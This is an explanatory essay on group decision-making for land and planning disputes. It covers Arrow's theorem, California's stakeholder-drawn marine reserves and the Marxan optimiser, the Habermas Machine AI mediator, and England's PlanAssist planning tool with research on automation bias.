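No change to the counting method can remove all such problems. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof about rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He showed that a rule can meet three conditions only if it makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. First, the rule must give a consistent group ranking whatever people's preferences are. Second, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. Third, the group's order of any two options must depend only on how people rank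 those two.

The Borda rule breaks the condition about pairs, as the half-and-half example showed. Comparing plans two at a time by majority vote meets that condition but can produce a circle. Suppose a third of voters rank the plans reservoir, forest, half-and-half. Another third rank them forest, half-and-half, reservoir, and the rest rank them half-and-half, reservoir, forest. Two-thirds then prefer the reservoir to the forest, two-thirds prefer the forest to half-and-half, and two-thirds prefer half-and-half to the reservoir, so each plan loses to one of the others.

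The theorem shows that every voting rule fails on some set of rankings, but those may not be the rankings people actually have. It doesn't show that voting is meaningless or that all voting rules are equally bad. Majority voting works when there are only two options. It also avoids circles when options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their favourite, which may be true of the height of a dam. An authority can check whether several reasonable rules lead to the same plan, and if they do, the choice of rule hardly matters.

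The theorem also applies only to rankings, whereas swing weights show how strongly a person prefers one improvement to another. Adding up people's weighted scores can therefore avoid Arrow's result, but the analyst has to assume that a point means the same for a family losing its home as for a household with a wet cellar.

Arrow's result also does not favour leaving the decision to an expert or a machine. A system that combines people's rankings faces the same limits as a committee counting ballots by hand, and an official who ignores the rankings and decides alone is close to the dictator Arrow wanted to exclude. Residents can also change their rankings if they hear each other's reasons before they vote.

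## What changes when the people affected draft or debate the plan?

When an authority asks people what they value, analysts usually still write the criteria and draw up the options. Residents can take over some of that work by drafting plans themselves or by deliberating, which means exchanging reasons and perhaps changing their minds before anyone decides. California let stakeholders draft plans for almost its entire coast. The results show that the stakeholders had knowledge that an optimiser lacked, but also that they overlooked some people.

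### Stakeholders draw the map

California's Marine Life Protection Act of 1999 requires a network of protected areas in state waters, which extend three nautical miles from shore. Some areas ban all fishing and gathering, and others allow certain kinds. State staff led the first attempt to draw the network, and the public resisted it. In 2004, the state started again with regional stakeholder groups. According to California Sea Grant, a marine research programme, the members came from local governments, public agencies, conservation groups, and the fishing and tourism industries.

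*A Study of the Stakeholder Experience in Developing Marine Protected Areas* (Grifman, McCreary and Cowart, 2016) describes how stakeholders drafted proposals for protected areas in southern California. More than 60 of them met between October 2008 and September 2009. They drew boundaries in MarineMap, a web-based program that let them test the ecological effects of each design. After each of three rounds, scientists scored the proposals against guidelines on the reserves' size, spacing and habitats. The first round ended with nine proposals and the last with three. A policy task force then merged the three into one plan, which the state's Fish and Game Commission adopted in December 2010. The plan created 50 protected areas and two special closures, covering 15 per cent of the region's state waters.

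Members praised MarineMap but disliked the final plan. The 45 who answered a survey rated their satisfaction with it at 2.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. Grifman sat on the stakeholder group and McCreary worked as a facilitator, so they are not outside judges, but they are frank about the faults of the process. People who fished outnumbered those who didn't. Nobody had promised to adopt a plan that all sides agreed on, so members had little reason to compromise. The organisers also eliminated one proposal after a straw vote, restored it when conservationists objected, and eliminated it again when fishers objected.

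The plan also fell short of the scientists' guidelines. Just over half of the 50 areas protect enough to count towards the law's ecological goals, and ten of those are smaller than the recommended minimum.

### How Marxan chooses reserves

Software can draft reserves too. The best-known program is Marxan, which Ian Ball and Hugh Possingham developed. Planners used it to rezone the Great Barrier Reef, which they had divided into 16,000 units, according to OpenChannels, a website for ocean planners.

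The user divides the sea into units, gives each unit a cost, and sets a target for each habitat, such as 30 per cent of the kelp forest. Marxan then searches for the set of units that meets every target with the lowest value of

total cost of the units + b × length of the reserves' boundaries

where b is a number the user chooses. A larger b produces fewer and more compact reserves, which are easier to enforce. The habitat targets are constraints.

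Marxan searches by simulated annealing, repeatedly adding or removing a unit and keeping the change if it improves the result. It sometimes also keeps a change that makes the result worse, because otherwise it could get stuck on a mediocre set that no single change would improve. Each run can end with a different set of reserves, and counting how often a unit appears across many runs is useful in a negotiation. The targets are hard to meet without a unit that appears in 980 of 1,000 solutions, while stakeholders can probably swap one that appears in 300 for another.

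Klein, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Striking a Balance between Biodiversity Conservation and Socioeconomic Viability*, tested Marxan on California's central coast. They divided the water into 1,381 units, most of them one nautical mile square, and required solutions to include 30 per cent of each of 47 habitats and other natural features. The table shows the best solution for each of three definitions of the problem.

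| What Marxan tried to keep low | Area protected (square kilometres) | Fishing effort lost |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the reserves | 877 | 31.7% |
| Lost commercial and recreational fishing | 907 | 10.6% |
| Lost fishing, with added requirements for research, education and access | 894 | 10.6% |

All three networks met the habitat targets. When the objective left out fishing, Marxan's network was 30 square kilometres smaller, but the loss to fishers tripled. This matches the theorem about omitted attributes, except that here adding the missing concern required almost no extra reserve area. The third row is also encouraging because Marxan could place reserves near laboratories, monitoring sites, parks and towns without any further loss of fishing.

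Klein and colleagues compared 24 fisheries of very different sizes by measuring each unit's share of a fishery's total effort and adding up the shares. Suppose a small fishery makes 20 of its 100 trips to one unit, and a large fishery makes 200 of its 10,000 trips there. The unit's share is 0.20 for the small fishery and 0.02 for the large one, so closing it counts as ten times as great a loss to the small fishery. This prevents Marxan from sacrificing a small fishery just because few people depend on it.

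The formula then gave the commercial and recreational sectors equal weight, but under the best solution recreational fishers lost 3.9 per cent of their fishing effort and commercial fishers lost 17.2 per cent. A later version of the program, Marxan with Zones, lets planners limit the loss to each fishery and choose among several types of protected area. In a test farther north, this version met the habitat targets while every commercial fishery lost less than 9 per cent of the value of its fishing grounds.

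### What the fishers knew

A companion study, also published in 2008, compared Marxan's networks with four designs that people had submitted for the central coast. Marxan's networks protected at least as much of each habitat with less estimated harm to fishing. This was expected, because Marxan minimised the same measure of harm that the study used to compare the designs. Marxan also used detailed data on commercial fishing grounds, which the state had withheld from the stakeholders as confidential.

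Of the designs that people drew, the fishers' met the habitat goals with the least harm to fishing, according to *New research tests effectiveness of California’s marine protected area design* (2008) by Ecotrust, a conservation organisation that helped carry out the study. The fishers probably did well because they already knew where people fished. Marxan also relied on fishers' knowledge. Its commercial data came from interviews in which 109 fishers marked their grounds on electronic charts and rated the importance of each, so the study partly compared two ways of using what fishers knew.

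The cost data measured fishing effort, not income, and included recreational fishing only from boats, so closing a beach where families gathered mussels would have added nothing to the recreational cost. Klein and colleagues also had no data on habitat quality. Fishers tend to go where fish are plentiful, so a program that avoids popular fishing grounds may protect the poorer examples of each habitat. Klein and colleagues wanted stakeholders to check Marxan's results for such errors, and they presented the program as a way to support a stakeholder process, not replace it.

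People in a negotiation can also raise concerns that nobody has prepared data for. In southern California, commercial fishers worried that the reserves would cover all the clean water and leave them to fish in the polluted parts. Managers of an estuary near the Mexican border asked the planners not to put a protected area over it, because the new rules might block their work to restore the wetland. Marxan could have accounted for these concerns only if somebody had first turned them into costs or constraints.

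### The Kashia Pomo and Stewarts Point

The stakeholder groups had gaps too. In early 2010, the Kashia Band of Pomo Indians, a tribe in Sonoma County, learned that the state was about to ban all fishing and gathering at Stewarts Point. The Kashia call the place Danága and say their people came out of the ocean there and took human form. They have a duty to hold ceremonies there, which the ban would have made illegal because they involve gathering fish, shellfish and plants.

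Berkey and Williams (2019), in *California Indian Tribes and the Marine Life Protection Act*, explain how this happened. They write partly as advocates, because their law firm represented a tribe and a tribal organisation in the planning process. The regional stakeholder group included people from two other tribes but nobody from the Kashia, and nobody in the process identified Stewarts Point as important to a tribe. When the Kashia complained, commissioners asked why they hadn't taken part in the public meetings. The Kashia were used to dealing with outside governments as a government themselves, and it hadn't occurred to them that stakeholder discussions could close their most sacred place.

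The people who drew the reserve made this omission without an algorithm. They had maps, scientific advice and many public meetings, and members of neighbouring tribes held two of the seats. Stakeholders in that region were also fairly content, with an average satisfaction score of 4.03, compared with 2.5 in southern California, but a survey of participants can't reveal concerns held only by people who were left out.

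Two conservation organisations helped the Kashia draft an amendment that followed the scientific guidelines and allowed fishing and gathering along a strip of shoreline. The commission adopted it unanimously as an emergency measure in June 2010. The commission could correct its mistake quickly because the mistake was only a line in a regulation, and nobody had built anything at Stewarts Point.

Farther north, tribes intervened before the plan was final. In July 2010, a coalition of more than 20 tribes took control of a planning meeting to demand recognition of their rights, as PBS SoCal's *California Tribes Offer Critical Perspective on Marine Protected Areas* recounts. The planners had gathered a wide range of data on that coast, but none on how its 35 tribes and tribal communities used it. A project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, *Integrating Tribal Resource Use in California’s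 Marine Life Protection Act Initiative*, helped collect some of that missing data.

Even with the data, the stakeholders could allow tribal gathering in a protected area only by allowing the same activities for all recreational users, because state law had no category for tribal gathering. They did this, and as a result 7 of the 17 areas in their proposal fell below the minimum level of protection. The legal options would have forced them to choose between tribal gathering and strong protection even if every stakeholder had wanted both. Berkey and Williams describe how tribes and the state later developed a separate regulation for tribal use.

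### Marking the places that matter

Planners can use participatory mapping to find places like Stewarts Point before closing them. People mark the places they value on a map and say why, for example because they fish, pray or walk there. Analysts count the marks and compare them with other maps, or enter them into a program such as Marxan as costs or targets.

Brett Bryan and colleagues tested how well such maps match ecological priorities in *Comparing Spatially Explicit Ecological and Social Values for Natural Areas* (2011). They interviewed people in a farming region of southern Australia and mapped how much those people valued its natural areas for 31 kinds of benefit, then combined 12 ecological measures into a second map. The two maps were negatively correlated overall. People tended to value the existing parks, while much of the land with the highest ecological value was outside them.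 Only small areas scored high on both maps, although the habitats of threatened animals often did.

An optimiser using only the ecological map would therefore have missed most of the places people cared about, and a plan based only on people's marks would have missed much of the land wildlife needed. The disagreement doesn't show that either map was wrong. People can't mark places they have never visited, so they might value an unmarked place if they knew it. The ecological map also depended on human judgment, because experts weighted its 12 measures.

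Counting marks also disadvantages small groups. If 900 people mark a beach and 12 mark a burial ground, a map of the totals makes the burial ground look unimportant. Separate maps for each group would show it more clearly. A planner can also treat a single mark as a reason to visit and ask questions. One mark at Stewarts Point would have been enough to start a conversation with the Kashia.

Some people have good reason not to mark a map. The Kashia told the commission that they could not publicly share the details of their ceremonies, and a map of graves can attract looters. Interviewers for the Santa Barbara project asked tribes about areas that planners had already proposed to protect, and recorded what people would need to do there if a boundary couldn't move. They combined the answers before giving them to decision-makers. This approach let the tribes protect the places they used without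 giving the state a full map of them.

### The Habermas Machine

Maps record what people value but don't let them respond to one another. Conventional citizens' assemblies do, by bringing a randomly chosen group together for several days to hear evidence and discuss an issue, but they are expensive and limit the number of participants. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could do some of a mediator's work. The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, called the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

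A group usually had five members, who didn't talk to one another directly. Each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The software combined the predicted rankings using a rule that kept nearly identical statements from splitting the vote, then showed the group the top statements. The learned models in Pittsburgh voted on food donations in a similar way, but here the models voted on paragraphs, and the members then ranked the results themselves.

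Members then wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the system used them to draft new versions, which the group ranked again. People preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. The improvement came partly from the criticisms. In a separate experiment, groups ranked statements drafted using their criticisms above statements drafted without them.

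The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, the system and a human member trained as a mediator each wrote a statement, and the human could earn a bonus if theirs was preferred. People preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than a skilled mediator. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the system wrote a statement in seconds and people needed several minutes.

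Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average after the mediated discussion, but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change.

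The researchers checked whether the system ignored minorities. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view. The first statements gave that view a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes this as a tendency to over-weight minorities. Some extra weight may be right for a land-use plan, because the minority often bears most of the harm. However, people's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

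### Agreement as an objective

The Habermas Machine also has an objective: to produce a statement that the group's members will endorse. Endorsement is a proxy for common ground, and a vague statement may be easy to endorse. Imagine four members want the reservoir and the fifth has grandparents buried in the valley. "The reservoir should go ahead with full respect for local heritage" might win all five endorsements, because the fifth member is glad that somebody mentioned heritage. An official who read only that statement wouldn't learn that one member had refused to let water cover the graves.

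Critics have raised a more general version of this concern. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choices of target, training data and counting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. That is true, but an authority would have to ask for such a statement and check that it got one.

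The experiments also differ from a dispute over land. Their questions concerned national policy, and nobody in a group stood to lose a home over the answer. The system doesn't check facts, so if all five members wrongly believe that the rock under a dam is watertight, the statement may repeat the mistake. The online assembly had no expert witnesses to correct such mistakes. Its members also never met, whereas neighbours who share a river may need to trust each other long after the decision. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post from Communications of the ACM, argues for this reason that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

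Some methods report disagreement instead of trying to remove it. On the online platform Pol.is, participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike. *Habermolt* (2026) describes this approach and one by Fish and colleagues, which selects several statements that represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. If it selects ten statements, a view shared by a tenth of participants should get about one. A council could then read the objection to flooding the graves as a separate statement.

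*Habermolt* also points out that even with faster mediation, participants still need time to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them, but this has the same problem as simulating residents, because predicted answers are not consent.

### Who comes to the meeting

People who speak at public meetings are not representative of the public. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns and matched thousands of comments on new housing to voter records. Speakers tended to be older than other voters and were more likely to be male and long-time residents. About three-quarters owned their homes, compared with fewer than half of all voters.

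Their opinions were unusual too. Nearly two-thirds of the speakers opposed the housing under discussion, and only about 15 per cent supported it. Yet in 2010, 58 per cent of the state's voters chose to keep a law that makes it easier to build affordable housing. Even a perfect AI summary of those meetings would have badly misled officials about public opinion.

The neighbours can reasonably reply that they should have more influence over a building than people on the other side of the state, because they will live with the noise and traffic. But the families who would move in are affected at least as much, and they can't attend as residents because they don't live there yet.

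Making meetings easier to attend may not be enough. The same researchers and a colleague studied online meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that the speakers were still unrepresentative. Random selection addresses the problem more directly. An organiser invites people by lottery, then chooses a group from the volunteers to match the population in age, income and other respects. Most people invited decline, so the group may still contain too many people who enjoy politics, but it won't consist mainly of those who came to stop a project.

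Payment matters because participation can take a lot of time. The southern California group held eight multi-day meetings and six work sessions in a year, a total of at least 22 days. An agency employee could attend on a salary, while a fisher who worked alone would lose income for those days. Paying for people's time, childcare and travel would make such a group less dependent on those who can afford to attend.

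But a lottery does little for a very small group. If the forty households in the valley make up 0.2 per cent of the region, a random panel of 50 people has about a 90 per cent chance of including none of them. An authority therefore needs to reserve seats for the people who would lose most, or negotiate with them separately. It also has to choose carefully who speaks for them, since members of two neighbouring tribes did not speak for the Kashia.

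### Consultation after the decision

Officials can invite the right people and still ignore them. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens have. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or correct their attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people can speak but can't make sure anyone acts on what they say. Citizens share or hold power only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

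By this standard, drawing a map gives people little power. The southern California group drafted three plans, but a task force chose what to take from them and a commission made the decision. A higher rung on the ladder isn't always better, because the ladder measures how much power participants have, not whether they are the right people to have it. Coastal waters belong to the whole state, and if the southern California group, which fishing interests dominated, had held full control, it might have protected even less habitat.

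Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warn of "participation-washing", in which developers use people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label training images participate through their work but gain no say over the system. The 109 fishers who described their grounds to interviewers supplied valuable data, but the interviews themselves gave them no control over how planners used it. If residents mark graves on a map, they should know beforehand whether the map will protect the graves or only help a developer estimate the cost of moving them.

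Disputes over data centres, which house the computers for AI and other online services, show why it matters when residents learn of a plan. In Tucson, Arizona, officials discussed a large data centre called Project Blue under non-disclosure agreements, so residents learned important details late. After angry public meetings, the city council voted unanimously in August 2025 not to bring the site into the city, but the developer continued with the project outside the city. In Prince William County, Virginia, a hearing on a huge data-centre development lasted more than 24 hours before the county board approved it in December 2023. A judge voided the approval in 2025 because the county had not advertised the hearing properly.

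Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have recommended community benefit agreements for data centres. These are contracts in which a developer makes promises to a community, for example about jobs, noise or payments for local services. They can give residents more than a hearing does, because residents can enforce them. But they mostly settle the terms on which a project goes ahead. They don't address the objection of a resident who doesn't want the data centre at all, just as compensation didn't address the objections of the Yavapai.

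Some communities put such projects to a local vote, which allows people to refuse. But a vote usually offers only yes or no, and who can vote matters a great deal. The town that would collect the tax revenue may vote yes, while the people who would hear the cooling fans live just across the town line and can't vote.

Starting early helps with all of these problems. If residents join before anyone has chosen a site, they can change the criteria and suggest other places. Once a company has bought the land, officials have much less to offer. An authority can also promise to publish a response to each concern, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing. If software helps to rank the plans, the authority should also state whether the concern became an objective, a constraint or neither. Residents would then know what the program had left out while they could still object.

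### A right to refuse

An authority can publish a response and still say no to everyone. For a few concerns, the people affected may need the power to say no themselves. Many California tribes were offended that the state grouped them with recreational fishers and local businesses as stakeholders, because they were governments whose claims to the coast were older than the state. The Santa Barbara project recommended that the state involve them both as stakeholders and as sovereign nations. They could then help draw the map as stakeholders and also negotiate directly with the state as nations, without having to win over competing interest groups.

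A right to refuse can do harm if too many people have it. If every neighbour in Massachusetts could veto a building, the state would probably build very little housing, and the families who needed it would have no veto of their own. An authority could limit the right to people who would lose their home, a sacred place or something a government had promised them. It would have to decide who has the right before the search for plans begins, because afterwards it would know which refusals were expensive.

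The authority can then enter each refusal as a constraint and have the software search for the best plan that respects it. Klein and colleagues' results suggest that this may worsen the plan less than officials fear, at least where many different plans meet the same targets. Where only one site is suitable, no plan can avoid the conflict, and the authority must negotiate with the people who refused or give up the project.

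## Is a human's final sign-off enough?

Most planning applications in England are for extensions, loft conversions and similar work on homes, and a council planning officer usually decides them alone. The government is now testing an AI tool that reads the drawings, policies and neighbours' letters and drafts the officer's report. The government promises that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment, but officers can only weigh objections they have noticed.

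### From application to draft report

The tool began as Augmented Planning Decisions. England's housing ministry, MHCLG, is paying for it through an £8.2 million contract with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty, according to the UK government's June 2026 press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils started testing it in May 2026. It handles householder applications, which owners make to extend or alter a home. These account for nearly 70 per cent of England's roughly 350,000 planning applications a year. The aim is to cut the average decision time from eight weeks to four.

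According to Larter and Thacker's *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (2026), the tool extracts the main facts about the site from an application and flags gaps in the documents. It finds the relevant policies, gives a preliminary view on whether the proposal complies, and cites the passages so that the officer can check them. It picks out key objections from the neighbours' letters, then drafts a report with reasons and proposed conditions. Faculty's *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* adds that the tool recommends accepting the application, accepting it with conditions or declining it. The officer can change or overrule any of this.

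MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the tool does the administrative work and the officer balances competing considerations. These roles are hard to separate, because recommending approval for an extension that would darken the kitchen next door means treating the loss of light as acceptable.

In October 2026 the government renamed the tool PlanAssist and expanded the trial from three councils to fifteen (Urbanist Architecture, *Will AI really speed up planning applications?*, 2026). The new phase lasts twelve months and uses live applications, with the extra councils joining in three groups. The government hopes to offer PlanAssist to every council in England by the end of 2027, and councils will be free to decline it.

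### What the 58 per cent measures

Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, reported that PlanAssist reduces householder assessment times by up to 58 per cent. Urbanist Architecture notes that this figure refers to the officer's time on assessment tasks, not the applicant's wait. Suppose an officer used to spend five hours on an application that took eight weeks. A 58 per cent cut would save 2.9 hours. The decision would come weeks earlier only if the application had been waiting for the officer to have time, rather than for a missing drawing or a reply from the highways department.

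Councils must normally give neighbours 21 days to comment, so a four-week decision leaves them about a week to read the last objections, visit the site and ask the applicant for changes.

The saving for a whole department is uncertain too. According to the press release, householder cases make up nearly 70 per cent of applications, but MHCLG describes them as around 70 per cent of an officer's workload. If they are 70 per cent of applications, and each takes 5 hours while any other case takes 30, they take up only 28 per cent of officers' hours. Cutting the time spent on them by 58 per cent then frees 16 per cent of officers' time. If they make up 70 per cent of the workload, the same cut frees 41 per cent.

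All these figures measure speed. No published test appears to measure how often the tool misses an objection, or how often officers who use it reach a different decision from officers who don't. Urbanist Architecture notes that the early results also don't show whether the tool leads to more refusals. The Incubator for AI, which worked on PlanAssist with the ministry, published how often officials corrected its consultation tool, Consult, so it knows how to run at least part of such a test.

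Five of the fifteen councils are in London, where the planning committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, is investigating the use of AI in planning. The Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026), published on 25 November, announced that the investigation would continue. The committee could usefully ask those five councils for the missing figures.

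### How an objection can get past the officer

Suppose a homeowner applies to build a two-storey extension. The woman next door writes two pages, mostly about her husband's illness and an old quarrel over the fence. Near the end she mentions that he can no longer leave his bed and the only window in his room would face the new wall. An AI tool summarises her letter as "concerns about the boundary and personal circumstances".

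Everything in the draft, including the summary, is true, and the draft cites the right policies and quotes them correctly. Larter and Thacker write that officers "review every line the tool generates". An officer could do that here, find no mistake and approve the extension without learning that a bedridden man will lose his daylight.

Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, gives some reason to doubt that a busy officer will always open the letter. Psychologists distinguish between following bad advice and missing something because the machine didn't flag it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both on 80 students in a simple flight simulator. When the automated aid failed to announce events that were visible on the instruments, students with the aid noticed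 59 per cent of them, while students without it noticed 97 per cent. Those percentages should not be applied to planning, because planning officers are trained professionals and reading a letter is different from monitoring instruments. But missing what the machine didn't flag is the mistake that matters here, and an aid that is usually right seems likely to encourage it.

A draft can also influence what its reader thinks. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. An officer who starts from a report recommending approval has a similar handicap, because the task becomes finding a reason to change it.

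Time pressure makes both problems worse. MHCLG expects officers to spend the hours they save on complex cases and on talking to residents. If managers instead raise each officer's caseload until every householder application gets 2.1 hours, rereading letters will be among the first tasks officers drop. Officers may also not yet know where such tools go wrong. *Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning* (Raymond, Nummi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 34 planners in Finland, 78 per cent of whom had never used AI for public participation. The planners listed outsourcing decisions to computer tools among the risks.

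The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a well-known case of human review failing in government. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and one of its tools was a model that gave applications a risk score. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. PlanAssist gives officers far more information because it cites its sources, but the Dutch case shows that requiring human review guarantees little by itself.

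### Experiments on public decisions

The most relevant experiments have differing results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made imaginary decisions about teachers' employment. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human experts.

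In the first experiment, the 605 participants did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the experts'. The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. It also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants followed negative predictions more readily when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the experts. In the third experiment, the 1,345 civil servants neither favoured the algorithm's advice nor showed selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the benefits scandal, which had recently broken, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

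These are good reasons not to assume that officials will obey any machine. But the experiments compared two sources of advice, so people could have trusted both too much and still shown no difference. The contradicting information was also on the page in front of them, so the experiments didn't test what happens when the machine's summary leaves it out.

For *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans for home improvements. Some participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk. The estimates made their predictions more accurate, but also changed how much risk mattered to them. In the loans task, people became more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by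 8.3 per cent. In the pretrial task, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent.

Seeing a number on the screen led these participants to care more about risk, though nobody had told them to, and this counteracted the benefits of better predictions. PlanAssist's drafts emphasise whether a proposal complies with written policy. Officers might therefore come to base most of their decision on compliance and give little thought to the neighbour's bedroom, though no one has tested this on planners.

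The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the screening tool to show some wrong risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view of the case.

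That difference in access explains much of the disagreement between these results. People catch a machine's errors fairly well when they know about the case independently, but an officer who knows the objections only from the tool's summary lacks that independent knowledge.

### Why officers may still be better off with the tool

Officers who work alone miss things too, and they disagree with one another. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and 88 per cent with another in the same court. Planning decisions are rarely that arbitrary, but government inspectors overturn roughly a third of the householder refusals appealed to them. Two trained planners therefore often read the same drawings differently, at least in the close cases that owners appeal.

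A tool that checks every application against the same maps and policies could reduce some of this variation. It could also remind a tired officer about a protected tree or an earlier condition on the site. Its records make it possible to find out what was missed, while an unaided officer's omissions leave no trace.

Delay also harms people. MHCLG quotes the president of the architects' institute, whose survey found that planning backlogs had significantly delayed projects at 80 per cent of practices and that over 10 per cent had abandoned projects. An applicant waiting to build a ground-floor bathroom for a disabled parent, for example, has a stake in the decision just as the neighbours do.

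Many councils also struggle to recruit and have skills gaps that affect services, according to MHCLG's *Planning Skills and Capacity Survey 2026* (2026), although planning departments have grown on average. The strongest argument for PlanAssist is that it could give officers more time for contested cases. As with consultation summaries, that depends on councils not using the time saved to cut staff.

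How officers use those hours matters because they make much of the policy then. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, draw on earlier research to argue that officials mostly exercise public values where formal rules leave gaps. A planning officer can phone the neighbour, stand in her back bedroom and ask the applicant to set the upper floor back by a metre and a half. The best plan for both households may be one that the applicant has not yet submitted.

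### What an officer may lawfully weigh

English law also limits which concerns can count, with or without AI. An authority must follow its development plan, the local document that sets out what kinds of building are acceptable and where, unless "material considerations" indicate otherwise. A consideration is material only if it serves a planning purpose, which broadly means it concerns the use of land. Loss of daylight, overlooking, noise, traffic and harm to a historic building can all qualify, but a fall in the value of the house next door and the loss of a private view do not.

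The rule excludes some things that residents care deeply about. In 2019, the Supreme Court considered a wind turbine in Gloucestershire whose developer had offered a share of its turnover to a community fund. The council had counted the donation in the project's favour, but the court held that it was not material and that the permission was unlawful, because a developer may not buy permission with benefits unrelated to the use of the land.

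Personal circumstances are harder to classify. They usually carry little weight, because the building will outlast the people who live beside it. But in *Westminster City Council v Great Portland Estates* (1984), Lord Scarman said that ignoring the human factor would be "inhuman pedantry", and that it could count directly in exceptional cases. So a tool that files the husband's illness under "personal circumstances" and does nothing more with it may have made a legal judgment as well as a clerical one.

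Courts decide whether a consideration is material, but the planning authority decides how much weight to give it. In *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995), the House of Lords held that an authority may give a material consideration any weight, including none, provided the authority has considered it and acts rationally. Planning law therefore distinguishes between giving a consideration no weight and never considering it, although both have the same effect in an optimiser's weighted sum. Approving the extension is probably lawful if the officer considered the bedroom's loss of daylight, but may be a legal error if the officer did not.

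However much PlanAssist improved, an officer still couldn't take a lost view into account. Residents who want their council to protect a view have to argue for it earlier, when the council writes its development plan.

### Councillors and the new delegation rules

Until recently, a neighbour who feared that an officer had misunderstood their concern could often ask a councillor to "call in" the application, so that a committee of elected councillors would decide it. New national rules ended this for householder applications on 31 October 2026, the same day that Larter and Thacker published PlanAssist's time savings.

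Quinn (2026), in *Campaign Pack*, explains the rules to Liberal Democrat councillors, whose organisation opposes the rules. Officers must now decide every application in the first category, which includes home extensions and developments of fewer than ten homes on small sites. Councils may no longer send a case to committee because it has drawn a set number of objections, so an officer decides even if a thousand people object, though the officer must still consider the objections. Larger developments, listed buildings and work already done without permission fall into a second category. A committee can hear these if there is a strong planning reason and its chair and the head of planning agree. If they disagree, the head of planning decides.

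Eichler's *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns* (2026) reports that the Local Government Association, which represents councils, wants the government to review the rules a year earlier than planned because it fears they will weaken local democracy. The London Assembly passed a motion to defend councillors' call-in powers. Its *Leave planning decisions with local authorities, not the Mayor* (2026) also opposes the mayor's new power to take over applications for 50 or more homes that a borough intends to refuse.

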